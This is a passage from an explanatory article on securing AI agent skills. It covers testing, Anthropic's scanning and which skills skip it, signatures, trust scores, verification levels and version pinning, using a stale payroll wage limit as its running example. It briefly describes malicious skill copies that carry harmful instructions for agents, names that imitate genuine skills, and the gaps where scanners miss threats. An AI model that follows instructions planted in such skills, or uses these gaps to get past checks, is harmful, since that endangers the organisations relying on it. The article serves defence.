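Anthropic also advises organizations to require three to five sample requests from the author of each skill, including some that should not trigger it. It recommends that they then test the skill alone and alongside their other skills, on every model they use, and have someone other than the author review it. NVIDIA has a similar test stage and does not consider a skill ready for release unless it improves the agent's performance, even if it does well on security. A handful of requests will reveal a serious fault but can easily miss an occasional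 one. A skill that fails one task in five has a 33% chance of passing five tests in a row (0.8^5).

Anthropic recommends repeating these tests to detect drift, but this works only if somebody also updates the expected answers. Suppose one test asks how much Social Security tax an employee on $200,000 owes this year, and the manager entered $10,918.20 as the answer in November 2025. The stale skill still passes in September 2026. If somebody corrects the limit in the skill, it gives $11,439 and fails the test.

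### Scan results and what they leave out

On Anthropic's Enterprise plans, Claude can examine third-party skills whenever someone uploads or edits one. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes three results. A skill that passes installs with no message. A warning means Claude could not fully verify the skill, and users can proceed after acknowledging a caution banner. A fail means Claude found malicious content, and the skill stays blocked unless an authorized person overrides the result for that version.

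Some skills never go through the scan:

- skills that somebody uploads through Anthropic's API
- skills that were in the organization before it turned scanning on
- skills that users create with Claude
- skills that arrive through a connected MCP server, which gives an agent access to outside tools
- all skills in organizations that manage their own encryption keys, have Anthropic retain no data, or use its settings for US health-privacy rules

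Because a pass produces no message, a user who sees no warning can't tell whether the skill passed or Claude never scanned it. Uploading the same files again returns the earlier result, so a second scan probably wouldn't detect a change in a linked page. Anthropic warns that a pass doesn't guarantee safety and that the scan won't catch unintended behavior in a skill that isn't malicious, so it wouldn't catch an old wage limit.

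Scanners also miss many of the problems they are meant to find, at least on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. Xiong and Zhang's *After the Party* (2026) found that ClawHub's three scanners, which do not include Anthropic's, disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills they had all checked. Two people with security experience then judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, and decided that 69 needed human review. After weighting the sample, Xiong and Zhang estimate that the scanners had caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that needed review, but only among the 276 skills from which they drew the sample. The judges also flagged privacy and financial concerns, which a malware scanner may not look for.

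ClawHub's users do little to fill the gap. In June 2026, 78% of the registry's listings had neither a star nor a comment.

### Which version users get

An organization can require an owner's approval before a skill enters its shared library. According to Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization*, the owner sees every file, the scan result and the changes since the published version. The author can keep editing a private copy, but colleagues stay on the approved version until an owner approves the next one.

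This protection covers only one of the ways a skill can spread. Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude* explains that skills shared between colleagues update automatically, and requests through the API use the latest version unless they specify one.

| How a skill reaches its users | Who approves a new version | When they get it |
|---|---|---|
| Library, review required | An owner | After approval |
| Library, open publishing | Nobody | When the author publishes it |
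| Shared directly with colleagues | Nobody | The next time they use the skill |
| API request with no version number | Nobody | With the next request |

On Enterprise plans with scanning turned on, a new skill published under the open setting must pass the scan before others can see it. Owners' submissions skip review even where the organization requires it, although Anthropic advises authors not to review their own skills.

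The API is the riskiest of these routes, because anyone in the workspace who uploads a new version immediately changes what the company's agents run. Anthropic therefore recommends pinning versions in production. It also recommends computing a checksum, a short code calculated from the files, at review and checking that it still matches at installation.

### What a digital signature proves

In their survey, Jiang and colleagues recommend four measures for skills from marketplaces: author signing, dependency audits, monitoring after installation, and version pinning. Audits check for known vulnerabilities, and monitoring checks for signs such as unexpected tool calls or heavy resource use. Neither would catch the payroll error, because an agent that applies last year's limit can make the same tool calls as one that applies this year's.

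To sign a skill, a publisher first runs its files through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string. The publisher then combines that string with a private key, which nobody else should have, to produce the signature. A user computes the hash again from the installed files and checks it with the publisher's public key:

Verify(public key, H(files), signature) = valid or invalid

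If anyone changes a single character in the signed files, the hash changes and the signature check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these files.

NVIDIA signs its own skills in this way. Its signature covers the whole folder, so adding a file also makes strict verification fail. NVIDIA signs a skill only after scanning and review, but its *Verify Signed Agent Skills* states that signing "does not prove a skill is safe".

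A signature check doesn't compare the wage limit in a skill with the current Social Security limit. When the limit changes on January 1, an outdated skill still passes unless the publisher's certificate has expired. If somebody updates the 2025 limit of $176,100 to the 2026 limit of $184,500 without signing the skill again, the corrected version fails the check and the outdated one passes.

A signature also helps only if the user knows whose key to expect. The Paperclip attacker could have signed the harmful copies, and only someone who compared the certificate with the real Paperclip's would have noticed.

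### Publication logs and trust scores

A public log of publications could help with that problem. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) presents SkillFortify, a program that analyzes skills for harmful behavior. Bhardwaj, its author, proposes adding signatures tied to a publisher's verified identity and a log of every publication, but has built neither. Such a log might have shown on July 5 that the publisher of the Paperclip copies had no earlier entries, and on July 11 that the skills had changed.

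On a test set with 270 malicious skills and 270 harmless ones, SkillFortify raised no false alarms and missed 20 of the malicious ones. It caught only half of the skills whose names imitated a popular skill's, and none that reused the name of a company's private skill. Bhardwaj points out that nobody can detect such a trick from the skill's contents alone, because that takes a list of the genuine names. An outdated figure is also hard to detect from the contents alone, because that takes a current source to compare it with.

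SkillFortify does count age as a risk. It scores a skill's trustworthiness from its author, its behavior, its popularity and its history, then lowers the score for every day *d* since the last update:

score = original score × e^(−0.01*d*)

The score halves about every 69 days. If the manager last edited the payroll skill on November 10, 2025, it has 60.0% of its full score on December 31 and 59.5% on January 1, when its wage limit becomes wrong. Correcting a spelling mistake on January 2 could restore the full score while leaving the old limit in place. A skill that contains only its owner's decisions would also lose points, although nothing in it had become less true.

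Another proposal, from *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), is for a marketplace or an independent assessor to list what a skill can do and sign that list together with the version inspected. The list would be more reliable than a description by the skill's author. However, the paper warns that an assessor could miss some behavior, since a single test run covers only part of a skill's code.

### Verification levels

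Metere (2026) argues in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* that people who have to approve every risky action will soon approve everything without reading it. Metere proposes giving each skill a verification level, which the program running the agent would use to decide when to stop and ask for approval. The levels matter for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, because the program can undo reversible ones itself.

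| Level | What somebody has done | Which irreversible actions may need a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | All of them |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it keeps to a list of permitted actions | Those outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed trials with agents that try to do damage | Those outside the list |
| Formal | A program has checked a proof that the skill keeps to its list | Those outside the list |

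The trials for the "tested" level compare the set of changes that actually happened (D), such as deleted files, with the set of actions that the log records as approved and carried out (S). The skill passes if D = S, meaning that every change matches an approved action in the log and every logged action took place.

In 27,000 simulated runs, this comparison caught every fault that Metere introduced and raised no false alarms. It catches the four kinds of fault introduced by definition, so the result mainly shows that the program works as designed.

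The comparison covers the type of action and its target but not the content. Metere lists "wrong content on correct target" among the faults the comparison cannot catch. If the payroll agent sends the finance lead a register with $241.80 too little tax withheld for one employee, the comparison misses the error because the action and recipient match the log.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) describes how to produce the proof for the highest level. The proof establishes that every capability used in a run, such as reading a file or contacting a website, is on the skill's declared list. A wage limit is not a capability, so a skill with a complete proof could still apply last year's limit.

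At the higher levels, people also look at fewer of a skill's actions. That is the purpose of the scheme, but it means people have fewer chances to notice an odd figure. The payroll manager's rule that the finance lead must approve the register should therefore still apply whatever level the skill reaches.

### The conflict over version pinning

GitHub's command-line program can pin a skill to a chosen version with a single option. Its update command skips pinned skills so that people upgrade "deliberately, not accidentally" (GitHub, 2026). If the user names no version, the program installs the latest tagged release, or the newest files if there is no release (GitHub's *gh skill install*). A user can pin to a release tag or to a commit, whose identifier is calculated from its exact contents. The commit is safer because a repository's owner can usually move a tag to different files.

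Pinning a skill to one version delays corrections along with harmful changes. If a company considers updates every six months, a correction waits three months on average. Following Anthropic's advice to treat every update as a new deployment with a full security review adds to the delay. An owner who expects a long review may also put off a one-line fix.

A waiting period can protect against malicious updates without making factual corrections late. The harmful Paperclip instructions were online for 22 days, so a company that waited 30 days before installing any update from a stranger, and then checked that the skill was still listed, would have avoided them. The wait helps only if somebody discovers the attack in the meantime. According to Boston 25 News' *Social Security cost-of-living adjustment will rise 3.6% in 2027* (2026), the 2027 wage limit became public on October 14, 2026, 79 days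 before it takes effect. A correction could wait 30 days, go through a full review and still arrive on time.

For that to happen, somebody has to start in the autumn. The date to start is easy to set because US law fixes how the limit changes. Social Security Administration's *Contribution & Benefit Base* gives the formula for year Y:

limit for Y = $60,600 × (average wage index for Y − 2) / (average wage index for 1992)

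The agency rounds the result to the nearest $300 and never lowers the limit. It applies the formula only when benefits also get a cost-of-living increase, so the limit stayed the same in 2010, 2011 and 2016. The Federal Register (2025) published the formal notice of the 2026 limit on November 3, 2025, ten days after the announcement. An owner who checks in mid-November should have the new figure about six weeks before it applies.

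The check will probably not happen unless the owner is a particular person. Anthropic advises companies to keep an internal registry with each skill's purpose, owner, version, dependencies and last test date. NVIDIA's *Write Skill Cards People Can Trust* has a ten-part template that also covers known risks and references. Neither has a field for the date someone last read a fact's source.

An expiry date covers the case where the owner forgets. A wage limit that names its year already has one. For a fact with no fixed schedule, the owner has to estimate. Under the earlier model, in which a fact changes λ times a year on average, the chance that it still holds drops to *p* after

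t = −ln(*p*) / λ years

If the fact stated in a line changes once every two years on average, the line has a 90% chance of still being right after about 11 weeks. An owner who wants better odds has to set a shorter expiry date.

Pinning a skill freezes only its contents. If step 2 has the agent look up the limit in the official table, the company can pin the procedure and still get the new figure every January. The copy stored for agents without network access still needs an owner and an expiry date.

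### A record for one line

A provenance record for that copy, which the manager could keep in wage-limits.md, might look like this:

```
Claim:          Withhold Social Security tax at 6.2% on wages
                up to $192,300 paid in 2027.
Source:         Social Security Administration, "Contribution
                and Benefit Base" table, row for 2027
Date read:      November 16, 2026
Next revision:  Announcement in October 2027.
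                This record expires on December 31, 2027.
How to check:   Find the row for the year in which the wages
                are paid. Compare the limit and the rate.
Owner:          Payroll manager
Reviewer:       Finance lead, who read the table separately
                on November 17, 2026
```

The reviewer has to check the skill against the table, because comparing it with the manager's notes would not catch a mistake in the notes. If the manager and the reviewer each misread the table one time in a hundred, independently, both will be wrong only one time in ten thousand.

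The date the limit was read is separate from the date the file was last edited, so correcting a spelling mistake doesn't make the limit look newer. The record is still only text, and a careless or dishonest author could invent all of it. It is useful mostly because the source and the instructions let anyone repeat the check. In a skill from an unknown publisher, the source may also be a trap, as AIR's link was.

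Suppose an agent preparing the January 2028 payroll finds that this record has expired, or that there is no record at all. It should then do the following:

1. Try to reach the source that the record names or, without a record, the official source for that kind of fact.
2. If that works, use the figure for the right year, and tell the owner the old value, the new value and where the new one came from.
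3. If it doesn't, finish the work that doesn't depend on the fact and ask the owner about the rest.

The agent should not edit the skill, because the changed file would no longer be the one somebody approved. In Metere's scheme, a person must approve any change an agent wants to make to a loaded skill, and somebody must verify the new version before the next session.

An expired record can still be useful. Since the formula never lowers the limit, the 2028 limit will be at least $192,300 unless Congress changes the law. The agent can therefore keep withholding from anyone who has earned less than that in 2028. Few employees will earn that much in January, so the owner has time to answer.

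### The cost for a small team

Keeping records for every outside fact would take a lot of time. If a small company has 20 skills with ten outside facts each, writing all 200 records at ten minutes each takes 33 hours, and checking them once a year at five minutes each takes another 17. The company could instead keep records only for facts whose errors cost real money and cause no visible failure, perhaps two per skill. Writing those takes under seven hours, and checking them takes a little over three hours a year. These times are guesses, but even one employee above the wage limit justifies the yearly check, since the expected loss from skipping it is about $990.

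Anthropic's products also give small teams less protection. The Team plan does not include scanning, and publishing to the shared library is normally open by default. An owner can require review at no cost, but in a company of three the owner is often the author, and an owner's submissions go through without review. The team would have to arrange separately for a colleague to read those skills.

Other measures take little effort. GitHub's program automatically writes the source repository, the version and a hash into an installed skill's header, and pinning takes one extra option. Verifying a publisher's signature takes a few commands. For a small team, signing internal skills is probably not worth the effort, because the version history of a shared Git repository already records changes and who made them. Formal proofs would be even harder to justify, and a person's approval is simpler for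 payments.

For the wage limit, a small company needs little more than the record and a reminder in mid-November. The reminder should go in a shared calendar so that it is still there if the payroll manager leaves.
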